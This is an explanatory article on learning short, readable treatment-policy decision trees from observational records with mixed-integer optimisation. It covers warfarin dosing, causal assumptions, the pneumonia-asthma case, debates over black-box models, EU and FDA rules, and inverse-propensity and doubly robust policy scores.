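# Interpretable treatment policies for high-stakes decisions, and how mixed-integer optimisation learns them from data

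## What is a treatment policy, and why is choosing one harder than making a prediction?

A treatment policy is a rule that maps what an institution knows about a person to one of a fixed set of treatments. Treatments here include drug doses, places on training courses, offers of housing and reminder text messages, and doing nothing is usually also an option. Doctors and caseworkers have always followed such rules, mostly unwritten ones. Researchers in statistics, economics and operations research now learn them from records of past treatment. Where a wrong treatment does serious harm, many of these researchers want a rule short enough for a person to read, usually a small decision tree. One way to find the best small tree is mixed-integer optimisation, a family of methods for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Whether readable rules are preferable and whether mixed-integer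 optimisation is the best way to find them are separate questions, though people often confuse them.

### A dosing decision

A starting dose of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, puts the patient at risk of bleeding if it is too high and of clots if it is too low. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the international normalised ratio, whose target range is typically 2 to 3 (*Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules*, 2023). The right dose can vary tenfold between patients (*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, 2023). *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) lists complications from wrong dosing among the most common reasons for emergency room visits.

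A doctor choosing a starting dose of warfarin can use the patient's age, weight, other drugs and, if a laboratory has run the test, variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1. A review, *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, describes two main ways of turning the genetic results into a starting dose. One is a look-up table in the drug's package insert, and the other is a regression equation that adds up a contribution from each factor. A policy tree does the same with a few yes-or-no tests.

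In *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021) sort warfarin doses into low (3 mg a day or less), medium (between 3 and 7 mg) and high (7 mg or more). A policy tree for choosing among these doses might look like the following, which is an illustration and not a guide to dosing. The tree first splits patients by whether they have two copies of the A variant of VKORC1. Those who do are then split by CYP2C9, with carriers of its variant 2 or 3 getting the low dose and the rest getting the medium dose. Those who don't are split by weight, with patients over 100 kg getting the high dose and the rest getting the medium dose.

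The end points of the tree are its leaves, and each leaf is labelled with a treatment. Every patient follows exactly one path from the top to a leaf. Two leaves can have the same treatment, as the two medium-dose leaves do here. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path. This tree has depth two, with three tests and four leaves. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* − 1 tests and 2^*d* leaves.

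### What makes one policy better than another

X denotes a person's recorded features, K the treatment the person received, and Y the outcome, scaled so that higher is better. For warfarin, Y could be 1 if the blood test settles in its target range and 0 if it does not. Each person also has a potential outcome Y(k) for each treatment k, which is the outcome that person would have under that treatment. A warfarin patient has three potential outcomes, Y(low), Y(medium) and Y(high), whichever dose the doctor picks.

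A policy π takes the features X and returns a treatment π(X). The policy value is the average outcome the population would have if everyone were treated as the policy says:

Q(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

In a small example from Jo and colleagues, half the patients are healthy and half are sick. A healthy patient has an outcome of 1 without the treatment and 0.8 with it, and a sick patient has 0 without it and 0.2 with it. With one yes-or-no feature and two options, treating or not treating, there are only four possible policies. Treating nobody and treating everybody each have a value of 0.5, treating only the healthy has a value of 0.4, and treating only the sick has a value of 0.6.

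In the same example, a tree of depth zero has no tests, so everybody gets the same treatment and the best attainable value is 0.5. Allowing one test makes the 0.6 policy available. Jo and colleagues write Π_d for the set of all policy trees of depth at most *d*. Once *d* is chosen, the learning problem is to find the π in Π_d with the highest Q(π). With no depth limit, the best policy would give each person the treatment with the highest expected outcome for people with their features. Raising the limit can never lower the best value attainable in the population, although a deeper tree learned from a finite sample may do worse on new people.

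Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, learned trees of this kind for unemployed people in Switzerland, with months of employment over the next 31 months as the outcome. With five features available, the best tree of depth one assigned men to vocational training and women to computer courses. The best tree of depth two split first on whether the person was a foreigner and then on past income, and it assigned 19% of people to language courses, which the shallower tree did not use. Knaus estimated that depth-two trees learned this way would add 0.43 months of work compared with sending everybody on a computer course, but the standard error was 0.52, so it is unclear whether they help.

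### What the records leave out

Each person's record holds only one of their potential outcomes. If the records held all of them, finding the best policy would be easy, at least in principle. A patient who started on the medium dose has a recorded outcome for that dose, but nobody will ever observe what the low dose would have done for that patient at that moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

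Learning a policy requires different data from ordinary prediction, as Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*. A prediction dataset contains each person's features and the correct label, while a policy dataset contains each person's features, the treatment they received and the outcome that followed. Researchers can test a predictor by holding back some of the correct labels and counting its errors. They can't usually test a policy this way, because no record shows which treatment was best for the person in it. Warfarin is a partial exception because a published dosing formula lets researchers reconstruct roughly which dose each patient needed, which is a large part of why it is so often used as a test case.

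Comparing the average outcomes of people who received each treatment is misleading because somebody chose who received what. In the earlier example, if doctors treat 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, the average outcome is 0.26 among treated patients and 0.9 among untreated ones. Anyone who went by those averages would stop treating altogether, and the population's average outcome would fall from 0.58 to 0.5. The treatment looks harmful because the doctors rightly gave it mostly to sick patients, whose outcomes are worse. Comparing treated with untreated patients separately among the healthy and the sick gives the right answer.

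In Knaus's Swiss data, people who took a language course worked 13.5 of the following 31 months on average, against 14.7 months for people in no programme. But the people caseworkers sent to language courses had earned less in the past than those in no programme, and 44% of them were foreigners on temporary permits, against 13%. After adjusting for 45 recorded characteristics, Knaus estimated that a language course would add an average of 2.57 months of work across the whole population. For the people caseworkers had sent, the estimated gain was only 1.09 months, so the courses seem to have gone disproportionately to people who gained less from them.

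A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments at random. But trials are often unethical, impractical or too slow, and researchers then have to work from existing records.

### Three assumptions

To get from records to potential outcomes, researchers rely on three assumptions.

Consistency, in symbols Y = Y(K), means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the recorded treatment. It can fail when one name covers several different treatments. The Swiss language courses are a likely example. Knaus estimated that Swiss citizens gained about 3.6 months of work from a course and foreigners about 0.7, but the dataset does not include which language anyone studied, so the two groups may have responded differently to the same treatment or received different treatments under one name. Consistency also fails when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome,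 as it would if trained jobseekers took vacancies that untrained ones would have filled.

Conditional exchangeability, also called unconfoundedness or ignorability, is the condition Y(k) ⊥ K | X for every treatment k. It means that among people with the same recorded features, the treatment a person received is unrelated to how that person would have fared under any of the treatments. In medicine, according to Kallus (2016), *Recursive Partitioning for Personalization using Observational Data*, this requires the electronic record to contain all the patient information that the doctor used in prescribing, apart from the quirks of individual doctors and hospitals. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient is frail, chooses the low dose for that reason and doesn't record the frailty. If frail patients do worse on any dose, the low dose will look worse than it is, and comparing patients with the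 same recorded features will not correct the error. This is probably the assumption to worry about most, because it cannot be tested from the data, and Jo and colleagues write that checking it in practice is impossible.

The last assumption, positivity, is that people with any combination of features had some chance of receiving each treatment, written P(K = k | X = x) > 0 for every k and x. If doctors never give the high starting dose to light, elderly patients with both gene variants, the records contain no evidence about its effect on them, and any estimate is an extrapolation from other people. Knaus faced a similar problem and dropped the French- and Italian-speaking parts of Switzerland from the analysis because assignment practices differed so much between language regions. Even in the German-speaking part, the smallest estimated chance of being assigned to a computer course was 0.003.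 Adding features to X makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy, because fewer comparable people remain under each treatment.

If all three assumptions hold, then

E[Y(k) | X = x] = E[Y | K = k, X = x]

The left side is the average potential outcome under treatment k for people with features x. The right side is an average over people who received k, which anyone with enough records can estimate. It is the starting point for treatment scores, estimates of how well each person would do under each treatment.

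### Risk trees, effect trees and policy trees

Decision trees with different purposes look similar but differ in what their leaves hold. A leaf of a risk tree holds a prediction, such as a 12% chance of a serious bleed. A leaf of an effect tree holds a comparison, such as a bleeding risk four percentage points lower on the low dose than on the medium one. A leaf of a policy tree holds a treatment.

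Institutions often use risk predictions to decide whom to treat, choosing whoever is at highest risk. *Evaluating Treatment Benefit Predictors using Observational Data* (2024) points out that, in medicine, this practice implicitly assumes that the patients at highest risk will also benefit most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested the equivalent assumption for student aid. They used a field experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, in which randomly chosen students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial-aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. They then worked out whom to remind if only some students could get reminders. Choosing the students least likely to file on their own, which is how a risk-based policy would choose, did very poorly. Choosing by estimated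 effect did better than choosing at random. The best approach put students with a middling chance of filing on their own first and those least likely to file last. Reminding half the students in that order would have kept around 75% of the benefit of reminding them all.

Risk predictions can still be useful for prescribing. In the same experiment, choosing the students *most* likely to file worked well, and simple models built on predicted filing beat the fully flexible estimates of effects, which were noisy. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes an advertising case in which a tree that predicted purchases found the persuadable customers better than a tree that estimated the advertisement's effect, because the same features were informative about both. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024)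 reports that targeting by risk tends to beat random allocation, and that real datasets can be too small to estimate reliably who benefits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that there can also be moral reasons to serve the worst-off first, even if this lowers the average benefit. But risk predictions alone don't show whether the people at highest risk gain the most, the least or something in between. Athey and colleagues could tell because the reminders had been randomised.

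Effect trees come closer, but they are grown to separate groups whose treatment effects differ in size. Suppose the low dose beats the medium dose by two points in one group of patients and by ten in another. An effect tree should separate the two groups, but doing so doesn't improve a policy tree unless the low dose is scarce, since both groups get the same treatment. A tree of depth two has only three tests, which are better used where the best treatment changes. Kallus similarly objects that fitting a separate outcome model for each treatment and then picking the best prediction means trying to learn much more than the choice requires.

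Having more than two treatments adds a further problem. An effect is a difference in outcome between two treatments, so for three doses an analyst needs one tree comparing medium with low and another comparing high with low. Jo and colleagues note that these trees may split the patients differently. To prescribe a dose, someone has to combine the trees, and the resulting rule can be much harder to read than either tree alone.

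## Why do people responsible for high-stakes decisions want a rule they can read?

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole path from input to decision. The usual alternative is a black box, which Rudin (2018) defines in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or a company's secret. A policy tree of depth two is interpretable, unlike a policy that combines the votes of a thousand deep trees. Jo and colleagues, who have scarce housing and donor organs in mind, want treatment policies to be readable so that policymakers and the people subject to the policies can audit them.

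People want a rule they can read for several reasons, and the evidence for these reasons varies a good deal. They may want to find mistakes before the rule goes into use, appeal against a decision, or defend one in public. They may also need to apply the rule without a computer or persuade sceptical doctors to use it.

### Catching errors

The best-known example of a reader catching an error is a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much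 simpler method. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The project also tried a system that produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on the case, the researchers took this to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

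A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home, withdrawing the treatment that was keeping them alive. The rule fails as a treatment policy because the models estimated E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever care patients had received, while an admission decision depends on E[Y(home) | X] and E[Y(hospital) | X]. Trying to estimate those two quantities would not have been enough either. If nearly all asthma patients went to hospital, the records contain very little about how they fare at home, and positivity nearly fails.

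The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew of ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or removing asthma from the features, but they dropped the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model also had a negative weight on asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

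Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each curve as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, the highest of the five methods they compared, with random forests at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. The model showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons, and the original project had not recognised either problem. An odd shape in the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever recorded the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

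People responsible for high-stakes decisions want a rule they can read so that they can find serious errors, some of which would have killed people. But readability did not prevent the asthma error, which appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and the newer model. Somebody noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted common knowledge, and an equally wrong rule that sounded sensible might well have gone unnoticed. People on the original project missed the problems with lung disease and chest pain even though they had readable models.

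A policy tree's leaf that sends asthma patients home would be at least as easy to question as a negative weight for asthma. The error would be harder to spot if it were in the treatment scores used to learn the tree and the tree never mentioned asthma.

### Contesting and defending a decision

Suppose a city uses a tree of depth two to decide who is offered supported housing. An applicant who is turned down can see the two tests that led to the refusal, and can object that the city has a fact wrong, that a threshold is arbitrary or that the city should not use a particular feature. Rehill (2022), in *Policy Learning for Many Outcomes of Interest*, similarly suggests that recipients and providers may both benefit from clear eligibility rules.

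A rule is much harder to argue about when nobody can see it. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused it of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS did not use it. If the rule had been public, anyone could have checked which features it used, and people could have gone on to debate whether it was fair.

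People cannot read even a simple rule if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin points out that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if the company published the model. However, people can game a rule they can read. An applicant might misreport a fact to reach a better leaf, for example. Rudin replies that a well-designed system rewards real improvement, so people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit scores. That works for some features, but a housing rule that gives priority to people in worse health should not encourage applicants to get sicker. Such a rule needs features that officials can verify.

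Defending a decision takes more than showing how the rule reached it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish an explanation of why a reasoner arrived at a judgement from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A policy tree provides the explanation immediately, but the justification has to come from evidence that people in each leaf do better under the treatment it assigns. Knaus's one-test tree, which sent unemployed men to vocational training and women to computer courses, is very easy to read, yet an official would still have trouble defending it to a woman who wanted vocational training. Because the tree is readable, the official can see this problem and reject the tree before anyone has to defend it.

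Reading a rule also shows an official what it leaves out. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor using the warfarin tree from earlier can see that it omits frailty, and can choose a lower dose for a frail patient. But the policy value assumes that doctors always follow the tree. If they make exceptions, the actual results could be better or worse than the estimate.

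### Applying the rule and getting it adopted

Staff can apply a short tree from a printed card. Rehill lists as an advantage of policy trees that people can use them without running a new prediction for each case. This matters less where every clinic has a computer, but a short tree also needs fewer facts. COMPAS needs more than 130. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%. The warfarin tree uses two facts about each patient, so the same error rate would affect about 2% of patients. A single error may matter more in a tree, though, because it can send a patient down the wrong branch, whereas it may hardly change a score based on 130 entries.

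One argument for a readable rule is that a policy does no good if experts ignore it. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better results. This aversion is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque. Doctors choosing treatments could easily belong to all three groups.

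A less accurate tool may help patients more if doctors are readier to use it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a black-box policy would prevent 10 deaths per thousand patients if doctors always followed it, and a readable one would prevent 8. If doctors follow the black box for half of their patients and the readable policy for 80%, and the patients they make exceptions for are typical, the black box prevents 5 deaths per thousand and the readable policy 6.4. This advantage depends entirely on the difference in uptake, which researchers would have to measure for the policy in question, and which would disappear if doctors got used to black boxes.

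Institutions don't always prefer rules they can read. Rudin reports that very simple models predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool, and that this has not slowed the justice system's move towards such tools. Part of the reason is that a company can charge for each use of a secret score, but would probably struggle to profit from three short rules.

### Why not explain the black box instead?

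Many researchers hope to keep the black box and explain it, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates it. The explanation might list the few features that appear to have led a dosing policy to recommend the low dose for a patient.

Rudin's main objection is that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, because people could use the explanation instead. Rudin argues that if the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

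That last step seems too strong, because whoever runs both models can compare their outputs for each person and see where they disagree. The worse problem is that the models can agree for different reasons, as might have happened with ProPublica's model of COMPAS. An explanation can predict the black box's output very well from features the black box never uses, and comparing outputs will not reveal this.

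Explanations can also leave out too much. A common method in image recognition highlights the parts of a photograph that a network relied on, but doesn't show how the network used them. In an example Rudin gives, the highlighted areas of a photograph of a dog are essentially the same whether the method is explaining why the picture might show a Siberian husky or why it might show a transverse flute.

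Rudin argues that choosing a readable model often doesn't mean losing much accuracy. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them.

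The three rules came from CORELS, an algorithm whose purpose-built search found the best possible list in under a minute. So someone can accept all of Rudin's argument for readable rules without accepting that mixed-integer optimisation is the best way to find them.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problems may need a black box, but reports never having encountered one. Justin and colleagues similarly prefer interpretable models in high-stakes settings when the task and the data allow it and the loss of accuracy is low.

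The pneumonia researchers went further than this condition requires, giving up the neural networks even though this lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77 on one dataset. Later readable models closed similar gaps, at least on the other pneumonia dataset, but the researchers could not have known that they would.

The condition is harder to apply to treatment policies than to predictions. Rudin's examples are mostly predictions, where an analyst can count errors and see whether two models perform equally well. A policy's value has to be estimated, often roughly, and Knaus's estimate of the gain from depth-two trees was smaller than its standard error. With that much noise, a readable policy and a black box could look equal when one is considerably better. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof, and Rudin would put it on whoever wants to sell the black box.

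### Should tested accuracy come first?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, whether something works should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree, summarise his argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients mostly want treatments that work, so choosing a less accurate model puts their health at risk. London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

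The public may also put accuracy before interpretability, at least in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Medical history also offers some support for this priority, because a treatment with a convincing rationale can go on harming patients for a long time if nobody tests it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make a recurrence less likely, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

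Asthma patients did die less often under the care that hospitals were giving them. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts this, describing the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. On this view, the researchers' mistake was to use predictions of death under existing care to decide what care to give, and the remedy is to use each model only for the task it was tested on. That seems right but incomplete. The widespread use of risk scores to allocate treatment suggests that people often make this mistake, and the pneumonia researchers discovered theirs by reading a rule.

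The comparison with drugs also does not fully carry over to treatment policies. Doctors can be confident in a drug with an unknown mechanism if randomised trials have shown that patients who take it do better. A policy learned from records has usually not been tested this way, and the estimate of its value rests partly on assumptions that nobody can check. London's standard would require a trial of the policy itself. If a black-box policy did better than a readable one in a good trial, there would be a strong case for using it, and doctors would have much less need to read it to catch errors. Without a trial, having a doctor read the rule is one of the few checks available.

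Hatherley and colleagues give a different reply, that accuracy is not the same as benefit to patients. A diagnostic tool can outperform experts in a validation study without helping patients, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with its output. They write that there is little evidence so far that even the most accurate systems benefit patients. The same argument applies to interpretable tools, which also have to be shown to help patients. They also describe pathologists who wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and so didn't need it to be very accurate. Low accuracy is harder to accept in a treatment policy, because its output is the treatment itself.

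They expect black boxes to bring substantial benefits to medicine, and object only to always putting accuracy first. Blackman, reviewing the arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

### Do readable models help the people who use them?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. The predictions were the same in every group for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

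In the first experiment, 1,250 people each priced twelve apartments. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the two-feature model and how it worked best guessed its predictions, which supports the argument about staff applying a rule by hand. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

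For the strangest apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings corrected its mistake less than people who could not. The eight-feature model with visible workings gave the worst results overall. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, produced much the same results.

The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who priced all the apartments themselves before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

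weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *u*₂ the revised one and *m* the model's prediction. A value of 1 means that the person adopted the model's price, and 0.5 means that they moved halfway towards it. The simple, visible model had no more influence than the complicated black box, and calling the black box a human expert made no difference. This time, though, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

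The researchers suspected that the workings had distracted people from the apartment, and that pricing it first had made them look at it properly. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw no warning, those shown the workings did worse again, but the difference disappeared among those who were warned.

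The readers in this experiment had a different job from those in the pneumonia case, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The pneumonia researchers were examining a model before anyone used it, with doctors to consult and time to think, while the participants were using a model to judge one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments by reading the model themselves and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to its predicted price. So readability may help the people who approve a policy more than those who apply it.

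The findings also cast some doubt on the argument about adoption, since people did not follow the readable model any more closely than the opaque one. But the participants could not choose whether to have a model, so the experiments don't show which one they would have adopted.

It is unclear how much of this applies to treatment policies. The participants were lay people, the models were linear regressions and the task was pricing apartments. The researchers say the results might differ for decision trees, expert users or medical decisions. A tree with three tests also has less to distract a reader than a regression with eight coefficients. A clinic introducing a policy tree could still borrow some of their suggestions, such as asking doctors to choose a treatment before they see the tree's recommendation and flagging patients with unusual combinations of features. Both would take little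 effort, although the researchers present them as ideas for further testing.

### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it does not require an interpretable model. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

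Article 86 covers AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. A system that allocates job training or housing could fall under it. Software that doses a drug is more likely to be classed as high-risk as a medical device, under a separate annex that Article 86 does not cover.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the amended *Article 113* moves the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and kept its original date, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according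 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it is uncertain whether anyone can make much use of Article 86 before December 2027.

The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Rudin complained that the law requires only an explanation and leaves it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate or complete. The EU Court of Justice partly addressed this complaint on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

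The court said that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the person affected how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation based on features that the system never used. A company can use a black box and still comply if it can explain the result faithfully. A policy tree makes this easy because the person's path through the tree is the explanation, and the neighbouring branches show what would have changed the result.

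In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language.

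This does not require an interpretable model either, because software that fails the condition can still reach the market as a regulated device. A warfarin tree that came with the evidence for each leaf would probably meet the condition more easily than a neural network. But the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so software that gave the same tree directly to patients would not qualify.

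## How can a policy be judged from records of past treatment?

A hospital that is considering the warfarin tree from earlier has records of past patients, but many of them started on a different dose from the one the tree would give them. Their records don't show how they would have done under the tree. Researchers fill this gap with treatment scores, the estimates of how well person i would do under treatment k, written Γ_i(k). The estimated value of a policy is the average score of the treatments it assigns:

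Q̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Γ_i(π(X_i))

Here n is the number of people in the records. The scores don't depend on the policy, so an analyst can calculate them once and use them to compare any number of trees. The optimisation model also takes these precalculated scores as inputs.

Jo and colleagues use three kinds of score, built from two quantities. The outcome model ν_k(x) = E[Y | K = k, X = x] gives the average outcome among people with features x who received treatment k. The propensity μ(k, x) = P(K = k | X = x) is the probability that a person with features x received treatment k. Analysts usually have to estimate both from the records, and a hat marks an estimate, as in ν̂ and μ̂.

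### The three scores

The direct method uses the predicted outcome as the score:

Γ_i(k) = ν̂_k(X_i)

For warfarin, an analyst would take the patients who started on the low dose, fit a model that predicts their outcomes from their features, and use it to score everybody, then do the same for the other doses. If the three assumptions from earlier hold and the predictions are right, each score equals the average potential outcome under that dose for people with those features. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the analyst fits the model without knowing which policy it will help to judge, so it may be accurate for people who hardly affect the policy's value and inaccurate for those who affect it most.

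Inverse propensity weighting uses only outcomes that actually happened:

Γ_i(k) = 1[K_i = k] Y_i / μ̂(k, X_i)

The term 1[K_i = k] equals 1 if person i received treatment k and 0 otherwise, so the score is zero for every treatment the person did not receive. Dividing by the propensity makes up for these zeros. If one in five patients with the same features received the low dose, the outcome of each patient who received it counts five times. Among people with features x, a fraction μ(k, x) received treatment k, and the average outcome of those who did was ν_k(x). The average score is therefore μ(k, x) ν_k(x) / μ̂(k, x), which equals ν_k(x) if the estimated propensity is right.

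The doubly robust score starts from the prediction and uses the recorded outcome to correct it:

Γ_i(k) = ν̂_k(X_i) + 1[K_i = k] (Y_i − ν̂_k(X_i)) / μ̂(k, X_i)

Suppose a hypothetical patient started on the low dose and did well, so Y = 1. The outcome model estimates the patient's chance of doing well as 0.6 on the low dose, 0.7 on the medium and 0.3 on the high. The propensity of the low dose for such patients is 0.2.

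| Score | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.6 + (1 − 0.6) / 0.2 = 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the same patient had done badly, the inverse propensity score for the low dose would be 0 and the doubly robust score would be 0.6 + (0 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −2.4. These scores are useful only when averaged over many people, not as forecasts for one patient, whose outcome can only be 0 or 1.

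Suppose the records contain ten such patients, and that half of them would do well on the low dose. Two of the ten received it; one did well and the other did badly. The direct method estimates the average outcome under the low dose as 0.6, which is too high. Inverse propensity weighting gives (5 + 0) / 10 = 0.5. The doubly robust scores are 0.6 for each of the eight patients who received another dose, and 2.6 and −2.4 for the other two. These also average 0.5, because the two recorded outcomes correct the model's error.

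Suppose the analyst also gets the propensity wrong, using 0.25 instead of 0.2. Inverse propensity weighting then gives 0.4, an error of 0.1, as large as the direct method's. The doubly robust estimate is 0.52, an error of only 0.02, even though its outcome predictions and propensity are both wrong.

### Bias and variance

The small error in that last estimate is no accident. Write Δ = ν̂ − ν for the error of the outcome model and δ = 1 − μ/μ̂ for the relative error of the propensity. Among people with the same features, the average doubly robust score is

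ν̂ + (μ/μ̂)(ν − ν̂) = ν + Δδ

The error is the product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right. This property is called double robustness. In the example, Δ is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, so the error is 0.02.

Dudík and colleagues derived the bias and variance of all three estimates of a policy's value. The variances below hold when the propensities are correct. Every quantity refers to the treatment that the policy assigns, and σ² is the variance of the outcome among people with the same features and treatment.

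| Score | Size of the bias | Variance, multiplied by n |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | \|E[Δ]\| | Var[ν + Δ] |
| Inverse propensity weighting | \|E[νδ]\| | Var[ν] + E[σ²/μ] + E[ν² (1 − μ)/μ] |
| Doubly robust | \|E[Δδ]\| | Var[ν] + E[σ²/μ] + E[Δ² (1 − μ)/μ] |

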